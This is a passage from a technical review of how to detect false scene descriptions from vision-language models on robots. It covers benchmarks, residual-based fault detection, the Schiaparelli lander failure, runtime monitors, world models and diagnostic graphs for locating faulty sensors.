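Some of the newest results come from a task closer to a robot's work. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 11 VLMs control a simulated robot during an evacuation alarm. The robot had to explore an unfamiliar building, record its objects and choose the safest room for people to gather in. The 16 buildings included homes, offices, clinics and schools. The table shows the results for the three commercial models when a separate program stored the map for them.

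| Model | Objects in the building that it saw | Seen objects that it mapped correctly | Map entries that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 59% | 64% | 68% |

GPT-6 Sol failed to map more than a third of the objects in clear view, and about a third of its map entries were false. The false entries include duplicates and objects in the wrong room as well as invented objects, so the rate of invention alone is lower. To save money, the researchers switched off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon. The models might do better with more reasoning, although the results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that their perception could improve only slightly.

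Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost further information when it had to keep the map in its own conversation history. In its final map, 92% of the entries were correct, but the map covered only 43% of the objects the model had seen. The model had never correctly recorded 45% of the objects, and it later lost about a quarter of those it had recorded.

In light as dim as emergency lighting, the share of seen objects that the three commercial models mapped correctly fell by an average of 31 percentage points. Dense smoke reduced the share of objects they saw by 39 points.

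Models also sometimes relied on a room's name over what they had observed. In one test, the researchers swapped the name of the room a model had chosen with that of another room and left the objects in place. The commercial models switched to the room that now had the familiar name in 22% of runs, compared with 5% when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Gemini 4 Argon showed no such effect, but its explanations were the least accurate. When it kept its map with the separate program, 40% of its checkable claims about its chosen rooms were false, even though it drew the best maps.

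A model that answers questions about a scene well may still control a robot poorly. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 1,000 cases. OpenAI's Astra and Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered 69.4% and 68.9% of the spatial questions correctly, but Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks and 41.8% of the manipulation tasks, while Qwen-Max completed 36.9% and 9.3%. Better scene descriptions would not prevent some of the failures, such as those where the model identified the right thing but then lost its grip on the object or stopped too early.

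### Finding the false words in a description

Benchmarks can also test programs that look for hallucinations in a VLM's answer. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between 27 teams. Each team's detector received an image, a question and an answer, and had to mark the false passages and classify them as inventions, wrong descriptions of something visible, misread text, miscounts or other errors. The answers were in Chinese, English, French and Italian.

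The organisers compared the characters each detector marked with those human annotators marked. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of characters that both marked by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark "a red mug", which has nine characters, and the detector marks only "mug", the overlap is 3/9, or 0.33. The best detectors averaged an overlap of 0.51. Their probabilities for each character correlated at 0.58 with the annotators' judgements.

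An imprecise boundary would not matter much to a robot, because marking the word "mug" alone would be enough to stop the arm. A detector that marks nothing in a false answer is a more serious problem. Depending on the language, 15.5% to 25.5% of the test answers contained no marked error, but the detectors left 30.7% to 46.0% unmarked. These figures do not measure how often VLMs hallucinate in general, since many of the images and questions came from collections meant to trigger errors, and most of the models that wrote the answers were small.

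Because this kind of detector marks errors in the text, it can flag an imaginary mug but will miss a bowl that the description leaves out.

### What the scores leave out for a robot

Omissions are hard to measure even in tests that count them. POPE and DO-Bench name the object in the question, which tells the model what to look for. A robot's planner might ask only what is on the shelf, with no information that would lead it to ask about a glass bowl. The building test is closer to this situation because the models had to select what to record.

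Most of these tests also use still pictures of scenes in which nothing else moves. The robot in the evacuation test received one image per step, and the objects stayed in place. In a real kitchen, somebody can put a bowl on the shelf after the VLM has described the shelf. A benchmark would count the description as correct because it was true when the model wrote it, but it is false by the time the arm arrives. Tests with some video, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, check whether a model understands what happened in a recording, not whether its description is still true when the robot acts on it.

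A model's average error rate is misleading when scenes vary in clutter. The model may do well on a tidy counter and badly on a crowded one where objects hide each other, so the average depends on how many crowded scenes the test contains. A developer would need error rates for scenes like those in which the robot will work. To estimate the number of accidents or alarms from those rates, the developer would also need to know how many descriptions the robot uses in a day.

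The scores also don't reflect how much harm an error can do. Suppose two VLMs have the same accuracy, each making one mistake per hundred objects. The first reports mugs that aren't there, and the robot loses a few seconds each time, while the second misses glass bowls, and the robot breaks them.

These tests would probably leave out the jug of bleach, because a photograph of clear liquid in an unmarked jug does not show what the liquid is. A good test question needs an answer that people can agree on from the picture, so benchmark designers try to remove ambiguous cases. Neuhaus and Hein dropped every question that their labellers could not settle, and Kelly and colleagues discarded whole groups of questions for reasons that included ambiguity. A household robot may still have to decide what to do with the jug.

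## Analytical redundancy: checking a description against a prediction

A benchmark can show that a model misses one object in ten, but it can't identify which descriptions are false while the robot is operating. To detect those, the robot needs something to compare each description with. The simplest choice is a second sensor of the same kind. Analytical redundancy replaces the second sensor with a calculation. Engineers use a model of the system and its other signals to predict what the first sensor's signal should be, and treat a large difference between the predicted and measured signals as a sign of a fault.

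### Residuals and thresholds

The difference is the residual:

r = y − ŷ

Here y is the measured value and ŷ ("y-hat") is the predicted one. With a perfect sensor and a perfect model, the residual r would stay at zero until something broke. Real sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so the residual varies around zero even when nothing is broken. Engineers therefore choose a threshold, T, and the monitor raises an alarm when the size of r, ignoring its sign, is greater than T.

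*Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides fault detection into two stages, generating residuals and making decisions from them. The threshold is part of the second stage, and raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. Suppose a depth camera's readings follow a normal distribution around the true distance, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, and a program checks one distance ten times a second. With a threshold of three standard deviations, or 0.06 m, a healthy camera's error exceeds the threshold in about 0.27% of readings, causing almost a hundred false alarms an hour. A threshold of five standard deviations, or 0.10 m, would reduce this to about one false alarm every two days.

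The higher threshold misses more faults. If a fault shifts the readings by 0.08 m, a check on a single reading misses it 16% of the time with the lower threshold and 84% with the higher one. Averaging reduces both missed faults and false alarms. The mean of 16 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.005 m, so a threshold of 0.04 m would catch this fault almost every time and hardly ever raise a false alarm. But collecting 16 readings takes 1.6 seconds, which is a long time when the arm is already moving.

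### Observers and parity relations

One way to obtain the prediction is an observer, a simulation that runs alongside the real system. In each cycle, the observer does the following:

1. It predicts the system's next state from its current estimate and the command sent to the motors.
2. It works out what the sensor should read in that state.
3. It subtracts this from the actual reading to get the residual.
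4. It moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading.

The last step stops small modelling errors from building up, but it also lets a sensor fault distort the prediction. Suppose a sensor measuring the position of a stationary object suddenly starts to read 0.10 m too high. After three cycles, the residual is still 0.073 m if the observer corrects its estimate by a tenth of the residual each time, but only 0.0125 m if it corrects by half, because the estimate has then moved almost all the way to the false reading.

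A parity relation needs no running estimate. It is an equation between measurements that holds as long as all of them are correct. For example, one sensor might measure the height h of a robot's gripper and another its vertical speed v. Over a time step Δt, the relation is:

p = h(now) − h(before) − v × Δt

If the gripper moves down at 0.10 m/s for half a second, its height should fall by 0.05 m and p should be zero. If the height sensor records a fall of only 0.01 m, p is 0.04 m. Either the speed sensor or the height sensor must be wrong, but engineers can't tell which from this equation alone. They therefore write several relations that involve different sensors and use the pattern of broken relations to identify the faulty one.

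Early parity relations compared readings taken at the same moment. Chow and Willsky extended them to readings taken over time, as in the gripper example. Because no model is exact, a relation can drift away from zero when nothing is wrong. They therefore treated the design of residuals as a minimax problem, which roughly means looking for the relations that stay most reliable under the worst likely modelling error. For instance, a relation that depends on the weight of the load would be a poor choice for an arm that picks up jugs of unknown weight.

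Both methods need a model accurate enough that a large residual indicates a fault, and both can detect only faults that change the residual. A scene description must also imply something the robot can measure. "There is a mug 0.80 m from the camera" implies something the kitchen arm's sensors can measure, but "the jug holds water" does not.

### The kitchen cases in numbers

The table applies the residual to the three false descriptions in the kitchen, using a depth camera with a standard deviation of 0.02 m.

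| False description | Predicted distance | Measured distance | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a mug that isn't there | 0.80 m | 1.30 m | 0.50 m, or 25 standard deviations |
| B: an empty shelf, with a glass bowl on it | 1.60 m, to the wall | 1.60 m | About zero |
| C: "water" in a jug of bleach | None | None | None |

In case A, the description implies a surface at 0.80 m, but the camera measures 1.30 m, the distance to whatever is behind the supposed mug. Any sensible threshold would catch this 0.50 m residual. Uncertainty in the predicted distance reduces the margin. If the VLM's distance estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the combined standard deviation of the prediction and the measurement is also about 0.10 m, and the residual is about five standard deviations.

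The check also requires that the predicted 0.80 m not come from the depth reading it is compared with. Many VLMs mark an object only as a point in the image, and a program then looks up the depth at that point to find the object's position. That program would place the invented mug at 1.30 m, the camera would measure 1.30 m, and the residual would be zero. The developer could instead base the prediction on the object's usual size. A mug should rise about 10 cm above the counter, but the camera would measure only a flat surface where the invented mug is supposed to be.

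In case B, the depth camera misses the glass too, so the measurement agrees with the false description. Lowering the threshold would only produce more false alarms.

In case C, no physical model predicts from the image whether a clear liquid is bleach or water, so the robot cannot compute a residual. This differs from a residual of zero, which means that a test took place. A program that reports "no alarm" in both situations would make an unchecked label look verified.

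### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Detecting an inconsistency does not help if the software then ignores it. In 2016, the software on Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency test lander, correctly found that the radar and motion sensors disagreed during the descent to Mars, but the lander still crashed. *ExoMars 2016*, the public report of the official inquiry, reconstructs the sequence (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

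When the parachute opened, the lander swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second. This was faster than its rotation sensor could measure, so the sensor flagged its output as saturated, or stuck at the limit of its range. While the flag was on, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at that limit. The result was off by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the lander as almost upside down. In fact, the swinging soon died away and the lander hung from its parachute, tilted less than three degrees.

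The radar then switched on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted this distance into an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. If the beam points straight down, an error of 165 degrees in that angle turns a distance of 3.7 km into an altitude of about −3.6 km.

The comparison between the radar and the motion sensors failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without them. They had considered only faults in the radar, so the software had no instruction to check the orientation and continued to combine a correct distance with a wrong angle.

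Schiaparelli released its parachute because its computed altitude was below zero. The thrusters were supposed to fire for about 30 seconds but stopped after three, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The rule for switching them off used the lander's total energy, which appeared very low because of the large negative altitude. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at roughly 150 m/s.

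The software lacked a plausibility check for an altitude below zero. Tolker-Nielsen recommends this check and several others, such as whether the altitude has dropped from 3.7 km to a negative value within one second and whether it fits the planned timeline. The software could also have rejected its orientation estimate, since the radar would not have received echoes from the ground if the lander had been upside down. Such checks need only a limit that no true value can cross, not a detailed model of the descent.

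The inquiry also found that the simulated parachute used in the design behaved much more gently than the real one, so the engineers did not expect the sensor to saturate. The sensor worked normally, but it kept its saturation flag on for longer than the 15 milliseconds the team had assumed. If the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded.

The detection step of FDIR worked, but the design assumed that any fault lay in the radar, and the recovery step passed an impossible number to the controller. A developer could make the same mistake by letting a kitchen robot proceed after several failed checks, reasoning that it cannot work without a scene description. Plausibility limits are also useful for the kitchen robot, for example to reject a mug that floats in mid-air or overlaps with the kettle. They would not reject the mug in case A, because a mug on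 a counter is plausible.

### Checking each step against its expected effect

When a planner writes down what a step should achieve, it makes a prediction in words rather than measurements. For example, after the robot picks up a box, it should be holding the box, and it should still be holding it while it walks to the table.

In *DoReMi*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a runtime monitor from such statements. A language model chooses the next skill and writes the conditions that must hold while the robot carries it out. A VLM, BLIP-2, then answers a yes/no question about each condition from the current image, normally every 0.2 seconds. If an answer is "no", the robot stops the skill and the language model makes a new plan.

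In one simulation, a humanoid robot had to carry a box and had a 4% chance of dropping it each second. It succeeded in 94% of trials with DoReMi and in 46% with an earlier method that checked only at the end of each step. Early alarms also saved time. Given perfect information about the scene, but only at the end of each step, the earlier method succeeded in 96% of trials and took 61 seconds on average. DoReMi with a fine-tuned VLM had the same success rate but took 37 seconds.

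The checks were less reliable in cluttered scenes. When the robot had to collect several kinds of food, BLIP-2 answered 35 of 138 questions incorrectly, and the robot succeeded in 37% of trials under the strongest disturbances. After training on 128 image-text pairs, BLIP-2 answered seven of the 138 questions incorrectly, and the robot's success rate rose to 91%. On a real humanoid robot, the same training raised the success rate from 20% to 90%.

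A yes/no answer also doesn't measure how far the scene differs from the prediction, so engineers can't adjust a threshold to suit the noise. Frequent questions also give the VLM more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly answers "no" once in a thousand questions. At five questions a second, a 20-second task requires 100 answers, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% if the errors are independent.

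*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of these questions with measurements. If a robot has to carry a pan with a lobster in it, for example, GPT-4o first writes the conditions for the step, such as keeping the pan level. A second model marks the relevant parts of the pan in images from two cameras, and depth data are used to convert these marks into a few points in space. GPT-4o then writes a short program to test the conditions. While the robot moves, a tracker follows the points, and the program calculates the pan's tilt and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit such as 15 degrees.

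This is close to a classical residual. The predicted tilt is zero, so the measured tilt is the residual, and 15 degrees is the threshold. The program can also raise the alarm before the task fails, because the pan tilts before the lobster falls out. The table shows how often simulated robots completed four tasks.

| Task | No monitor | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, with placement errors of up to 3 cm | 15% | 40% | 63% |
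| Stacking blocks, with a 30% chance of a drop per step | 22% | 77% | 88% |
| Sweeping half the blocks into an area, to within 10% | 0% | 17% | 75% |
| Pouring tea, with no disturbance | 20% | 0% | 50% |

In the tea task, the robot did better with no monitor than with DoReMi. Zhou and colleagues explain that a VLM can hardly judge a teapot's tilt from a single image, and that its misjudgements made every attempt fail. The tea figures come from only ten trials per method, but the robot also scored zero with DoReMi in all three versions of the task with disturbances.

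Code-as-Monitor depends heavily on its view of the scene. In a task of putting a book on a shelf, using one camera instead of two reduced the average success rate from 65% to 40%. With one camera, some parts were hidden, and GPT-4o mistook surfaces for lines when it wrote the program. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often the alarms were correct, partly because there is no standard way to score a warning about a failure that has not happened yet. The success rates therefore reflect how well the robot recovered as well as how well the alarms worked.

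Both monitors would have trouble with the kitchen cases because they test only the conditions a language model has written. In case A, DoReMi might detect that the gripper is not holding a mug, but only after the arm has reached for it. Code-as-Monitor would first have to mark the mug in the image. Shan and colleagues found that VLMs are much worse at marking targets when the target is absent, so the tracker might follow a patch of counter.

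In case B, the conditions would probably be about keeping hold of the jug and keeping it upright. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with transparent objects, a real robot succeeded in 93% of trials when someone moved the object during the grasp, compared with 67% for DoReMi. But that robot had been told to pick up the transparent object, whereas nobody has mentioned the glass bowl in case B. In case C, a language model could write the condition "the jug holds water", but a VLM would have to judge it from the same uninformative picture.

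The models in both systems are now old. Newer ones would probably answer more questions correctly and write better programs, but something would still have to prompt them to check for a bowl.

*Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (Chen, Aijaz and Deng, 2026) describes a system that detects faults without written conditions. It looks for changes in a three-dimensional scene graph, for example when one object is no longer standing on another. The main aim is speed, since a robot can hit something within about 200 milliseconds while a person needs about 500 to react. In simulation, the system shortened detection and recovery by up to 82.6% compared with systems that use large models for both. A monitor of this kind would miss a hallucinated mug that appears in the same place in every frame, because the scene graph would not change.

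### Digital twins

A digital twin is a software model of a particular place or machine, updated as the original changes. A semantic digital twin also stores what the objects are, what a robot can do with them and what should happen as a result. *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (Naeem, Melnik and Beetz, 2025) describes a twin in which the entry for a bottle records that a robot can pick it up, fill it or break it, and that it fills with water under a running tap.

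A language model uses these entries to plan a task. If an action fails, a program looks up which actions the objects allow, and the language model picks a different action. At the end, the system compares the state of the scene with the goal. Naeem and colleagues tried this on 14 household tasks in a simulator, such as putting a cooked slice of potato in the sink. At least one action failed in nine of the tasks, but the robot eventually completed all 14.

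Naeem and colleagues built this twin from the simulator's own object types, so its basic facts about the objects were correct. In a real kitchen, something has to observe the objects and enter them into the twin. If the VLM does this, it enters the invented mug too, and the twin then predicts a mug wherever the VLM reports one. An observer that corrects itself too quickly has the same problem.

A twin could help more if its entries came from another source, such as a person or an earlier, verified step. If that source had recorded that someone filled the jug with bleach, the twin would predict "bleach", the VLM would report "water", and the mismatch could stop the robot from pouring. This is the only form of analytical redundancy that might work in case C. It relies on the jug's history, which the current image doesn't show, and it fails if someone fills the jug while the robot is in another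 room.

### Learned world models as predictors

A world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the recent ones and the robot's action. It learns from recordings, so people don't have to write its rules as they do for a digital twin. When a robot closes its gripper, the world model can predict what the camera should show, and a program can compare that prediction with the real image. Some robots may soon have such a predictor built in. Dong and colleagues describe a growing group of "world-action models", which predict both video and the robot's actions.

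The difference between the two images can be small even when the scene description is false. In case A, an accurate world model starts from an image without a mug and predicts that the gripper will close on nothing. The camera then shows an empty gripper, so the residual is small. To detect the error, a program would have to compare the world model's prediction with the planner's expectation of a mug in the gripper. It could do this before the arm moves, but it would need another model to interpret the predicted image, and that model could also make mistakes.

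World models also hallucinate. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained one with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, ranging from robot manipulation to arcade games. They found that its errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data, and they distinguish three types:

- **Perceptual:** the model misrepresents the current image before it predicts anything. It may, for example, show a new maze with the walls of one from its training.
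- **Ignored actions:** the prediction looks realistic but hardly depends on what the robot does.
- **Diverging scenes:** the prediction departs from what is physically possible, as when the ball in a game of Pong jumps back into play after a point.

The second type would be particularly misleading for fault detection. If the prediction is nearly the same whether the gripper opens or closes, comparing it with the real image reveals little about whether the command worked.

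Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need no extra training. The first converts the predicted state into an image and back, and measures how much it changes. The second measures how much the prediction shifts as the model refines it, and the third measures how much the prediction varies when the model starts from different random noise. They adjusted all three for the amount of movement in the scene. On about 9,000 test sequences, each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the actual prediction error.

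The signals also separated tasks with hallucinations from those without. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. But measuring only the movement in the scene scored 0.80 and 0.93, so the new signals added almost nothing for diverging scenes.

On ten new tasks, the model's predictions were less accurate than a repeat of the last camera image. Further training on 50 recordings per task made them more accurate than the repeated image, so a developer might be able to adapt a world model to a new kitchen with a modest amount of data. But Hansen and Wang worked only in simulation, and they leave open whether their findings apply to larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors.

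Until a world model has learned a new kitchen, a large residual may come from a bad prediction rather than a fault. A developer could use the warning signals to raise the threshold whenever the world model is unreliable. This would prevent some false alarms, but the monitor would miss more real errors in unfamiliar scenes, where the VLM may also be least reliable.

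## Cross-sensor consistency checks and locating the error

A large residual means that a prediction and a measurement disagree, but either could be wrong. In case A, the VLM reports a mug and the depth camera measures a bare counter. The VLM may have invented the mug, or the mug may be real but made of glass, which a depth camera can miss. Finding out which source is wrong, called isolation, takes more evidence than detecting the disagreement.

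The robot needs to know whether the VLM or the depth camera is wrong before it chooses its next move. If the VLM reported a mug that isn't there, the robot can delete the mug from its list and reach for the jug. But if the depth camera missed a real glass mug, the same reach knocks it over.

Some systems skip isolation and always trust the same source. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) describes a driving system in which a language model compares a list of hazards that a model inferred from the scene with a list of detected objects, and keeps only the hazards that appear on both. This removes invented hazards, but also any real hazard that the detector missed. Pigey's rule of rejecting commands that name undetected objects is safer, because a mistaken rejection only stops the robot from picking something up.

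Physical sensors can also produce errors. A mirror can make a lidar record points where there is no object, and in recordings from *MirrorGuard* (2026), standard detectors sometimes labelled these points as a car. *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection* (2026) reports that noise in a stereo depth camera can leave surfaces missing, and that thin or reflective objects are the hardest to reconstruct. A robot that always relied on its depth camera when sensors disagreed would do badly with such objects.

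### What a third source adds

Suppose the kitchen robot can also feel for an object by moving its gripper slowly to the spot. The VLM, the depth camera and the touch sensor then each indicate whether something solid is there. The robot can compare these results in pairs, and a comparison passes if the two results match.

| What is wrong | VLM and depth | VLM and touch | Depth and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
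| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| VLM | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Depth camera | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Touch sensor | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| VLM and depth camera | Pass | Fail | Fail |

An error in the VLM and an error in the depth camera produce the same result in the first comparison, but each single error produces a different pattern of results across all three comparisons.

The last two rows are identical, and the last one is case B. The VLM and the depth camera agree because both miss the glass bowl, and the touch sensor contradicts them when the jug makes contact. A program designed for at most one error would attribute the error to the touch sensor, the only correct source, and might keep lowering the jug.

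To locate up to t faulty sources, a system needs at least 2t + 1 sources, which means three for one fault and five for two, and each source must face at least t tests. This rule comes from research on computers whose processors test each other, which goes back to the late 1960s. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars. In one of the paper's examples, five processors form a ring and each tests only the next. Each processor faces only one test, so the ring can locate only one fault.

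Touch is an awkward third source for a robot arm because the check is often meant to prevent contact. A camera at another angle could provide evidence before contact, but it helps only if it does not share the first camera's errors.

### Diagnostic graphs

A real system has more sources than this, and each can go wrong in several ways. Antonante and colleagues keep track of the possibilities with a diagnostic graph. For the kitchen robot, an engineer would build and use one as follows:

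1. List the modules, such as the VLM and the depth camera, and the output of each, such as the object list and the depth map.
2. List the failure modes of each. The VLM might receive an image unlike its training data, and its object list might omit an object, misplace one or give one the wrong name.
3. Write the tests and record the scope of each, meaning the failure modes that could affect its result. A test that compares the object list with the depth map has failure modes of both in its scope.
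4. Add what is known in advance, for example that a wrong output implies a fault in the module that produced it.
5. Run the tests while the robot operates. The resulting pattern of passes and fails is called the syndrome.
6. Find the failure modes that best explain the syndrome.

The graph has one node for each failure mode and one for each test or known relation. A line joins a test to every failure mode in its scope.

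Antonante and colleagues tried three ways of identifying faults from test results. The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that fits the results. The factor-graph method looks for the most probable set, using data on how often each fault occurs and how reliably each test responds. The third method trains a neural network to predict the faults from a graph linking them to the tests.

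The explanation with the fewest sensor errors is not always the most probable. Suppose the VLM and the depth camera detect no bowl on a shelf, but the touch sensor reports contact with one. The VLM misses one bowl in ten, the depth camera misses one in twenty, and the touch sensor reports a false contact once in a thousand readings. If a bowl is on the shelf half the time and the errors are independent, two missed detections are about five times as likely as one false contact. The factor-graph method could therefore identify the VLM and the depth camera as wrong, where the deterministic method would identify the touch sensor.

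Locating the error depends heavily on how the engineer models the tests. In one model that Antonante and colleagues propose, each failure mode in a test's scope has a probability d of making the test fail when the fault is present, and a probability a of doing so when it is absent. The probability of a pass is the product of (1 − d) for every fault present and (1 − a) for every fault absent. With d = 0.9 and a = 0.05 for two sources, the test passes about 90% of the time with no fault, 9.5% with one fault and 1% with two. This suits sources that make unrelated mistakes. It doesn't suit the glass bowl, because the test passes when both sources miss the bowl, which is the case where the model makes a pass least likely. The framework allows other models, so an engineer who knows about the glass could write a different one for that test.

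### κ-diagnosability

Antonante and colleagues also define how many faults a system can reliably locate. A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if every possible syndrome is enough to identify all the active failure modes correctly when there are at most κ of them. This means that two different sets of up to κ faults can never produce the same syndrome.

The kitchen robot with touch is 1-diagnosable because each single error in the table produces a different pattern. It is not 2-diagnosable, because an error in touch alone produces the same pattern as errors in the VLM and the depth camera together. Without touch, the robot is not even 1-diagnosable, so κ is zero.

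The value of κ also depends on how reliable the tests are. The table shows three types of test for two outputs. All three pass when neither output is wrong. The last column gives κ for the simulated car in Antonante and colleagues' experiment.

| Type of test | One output wrong | Both outputs wrong | κ for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Fail | Fail | 5 |
| Weak-OR | Fail | Pass or fail | 3 |
| Weaker-OR | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | 0 |

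The yes/no comparisons in the kitchen are Weak-OR tests, because two wrong sources give the same answer. A practical test of a VLM's claims is probably closer to Weaker-OR, because a threshold loose enough to allow for the VLM's poor distance estimates may let the test pass even when only the VLM is wrong. A monitor with a κ of zero can still be useful, but it is not guaranteed to identify the faulty source.

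### The driving experiment

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a driving simulator. They monitored four modules: three obstacle detectors, which used lidar, camera and radar, and a fusion module that combined their results. Each module's output could omit a real obstacle, include a nonexistent one, or give an obstacle the wrong position or class.

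Four outputs make six pairs, and three tests per pair make 18 tests. The first test checked whether both outputs had the same number of obstacles in the area both sensors covered. The second matched the obstacles between the two outputs and failed if any two matched obstacles were at least 2.5 m apart. The third failed if matched obstacles had different classes, such as a car and a truck. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys on the road.

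The factor-graph method was the most accurate overall. It correctly judged 93.3% of all failure modes, including 96.7% of those in the outputs and 83.0% of those in the modules. Of the 146 output faults in the test data, it identified 98 and missed 48, a recall of 67%. It also reported 17 output faults that did not exist, which gave it a precision of 85%.

Accuracy makes the monitor look better than it was, because faults were rare. A monitor that never reported a fault would have been right on 92.6% of the 1,980 judgements about outputs in the test data. Recall is more informative for safety; the monitor failed to identify 48 faults, about a third of the total. If the car had relied on the monitor to remove bad data, its planner would have received those 48 faulty outputs as good ones.

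However, a car can slow down without identifying which output is wrong. For detection alone, a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right in 89.1% of samples. The factor-graph method was right in 76.7%, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A robot could use the simple rule to decide when to stop and the factor graph to decide which sensors to rely on afterwards.

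In an extra scenario that the monitor had not been trained on, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres both the camera and the lidar missed it. Both outputs now showed a clear road, and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A controller that treated the end of the alarm as permission to continue would have driven towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that keeps a record of the obstacle and treats it as still present.

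The experiment used object detectors, not VLMs. Apollo's detectors all report obstacles in much the same form, with a box, a position and a class, so a program can compare their outputs directly. With a VLM, even the simplest of the 18 tests, which compares the number of objects, would fail needlessly on a crowded counter if the prompt limited how many objects the model could list.

### Turning a sentence into a test

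To check a VLM's claim against a sensor, a program has to work out what the sensor should measure if the claim is true. The table lists these expected measurements for several claims about the kitchen.

| Claim | What the robot can measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a mug in front of the jug" | Whether anything rises above the counter there | Before moving |
| "The mug is 0.80 m away" | The distance to the nearest surface in that direction | Before moving |
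| "This object is a mug" | Whether its height and width suit a mug | Before moving |
| "The jug is on the counter" | The gap between the jug and the counter | Before moving |
| "The shelf is empty" | Whether anything rises above the shelf | Before moving |
| "The gripper is holding the jug" | The gripper's width and the force on it | After closing the gripper |
| "The jug is full" | The weight on the wrist | After lifting |
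| "The jug holds water" | Nothing, with this robot's sensors | Never |

A test can refute a claim without being able to confirm all of it. For example, a mug and a tin of beans can have the same height and width, so a size check catches some wrong labels but misses others.

Distance claims are easy to test, but VLMs estimate distances poorly. In *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*, Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs photographs of 151 tabletop scenes and a list of possible labels. The best, GPT 5.4, named 95.9% of the objects present, though this score does not account for invented objects. But the VLMs' median distance errors averaged 192 mm, compared with 12 mm when a depth camera supplied the distances.

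These errors matter for case A, where the residual was 0.50 m. The VLMs' root mean square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, averaged 0.272 m. The residual is less than twice that, so with a typical VLM in this test it would be weak evidence that the mug is imaginary. Checking for something about 10 cm tall on the counter would work better because it does not use the VLM's distance estimate.

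Developers can also give a VLM less opportunity to invent objects by finding candidate objects before using it. In *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026), colour and depth images provide the candidates, and the VLM only labels them. Size checks help match the labels to measured objects. The VLM can still mistake a kettle for a mug, but it can hardly add a mug where the counter is empty.

This order can also help with omissions, since an object the VLM would have ignored is already on the list of candidates. Saccon and colleagues tried both orders. In some versions, a program divided the whole image into regions before the VLM labelled them. In others, including the one they used on a real robot, the VLM first named the visible objects and a program then looked for them. GPT 5.4 scored about 94% at naming objects in either order, but in the second, a bowl that the VLM does not name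 may never become a candidate.

### Relations between objects

A claim such as "the cup is on the tray" is also a claim about geometry. The system in *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) uses only the objects' measured shapes to determine whether one is on, in or under another, so the same scene always gives the same answer. A program could compare this answer with a VLM's, but it would still need a model to identify which shape is the cup.

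In *VLM-DEWM*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a factory robot that makes this comparison. Their system stores relations from a VLM as hypotheses and, between actions, tests them against measured positions. To test a claim that two objects touch, it checks whether the distance between them is small relative to the uncertainty of both positions. If the claim is that one rests on the other, it also checks whether the lower object could be supporting the upper one. After a pick-up, the object's position has to follow the gripper. If it doesn't, the system cancels the update to its records and looks for the cause.

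The robot completed 95% of 60 real assembly trials, including 20 in which the researchers caused a problem, such as making a part slip from the gripper. The three comparison systems scored 0%, which is hard to interpret because two-thirds of the trials had no such problem. The robot was much better at recovering than at explaining what had gone wrong, and only 37% of its diagnoses were correct. It found the cause at the first attempt in 6 of the 20 cases and after several attempts in another 11.

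These results do not show how many hallucinations the geometric check caught. When Tang and colleagues removed the geometric layer, success fell to zero, but that layer also stored the objects' positions, so removing it disabled much more than the check. A separate program also filtered out many perception errors before they reached the system. The check is not fully independent of the VLM, which rates the reliability of each new observation. If the VLM rates a good measurement as "bad", the system gives it almost no weight, and it can no longer contradict the VLM.

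### Checks that need contact

The software in *Show-Harness* (2026) uses the gripper's width to check for a failed grasp. If the gripper has closed on nothing, the software tells the VLM not to try again at the same spot.

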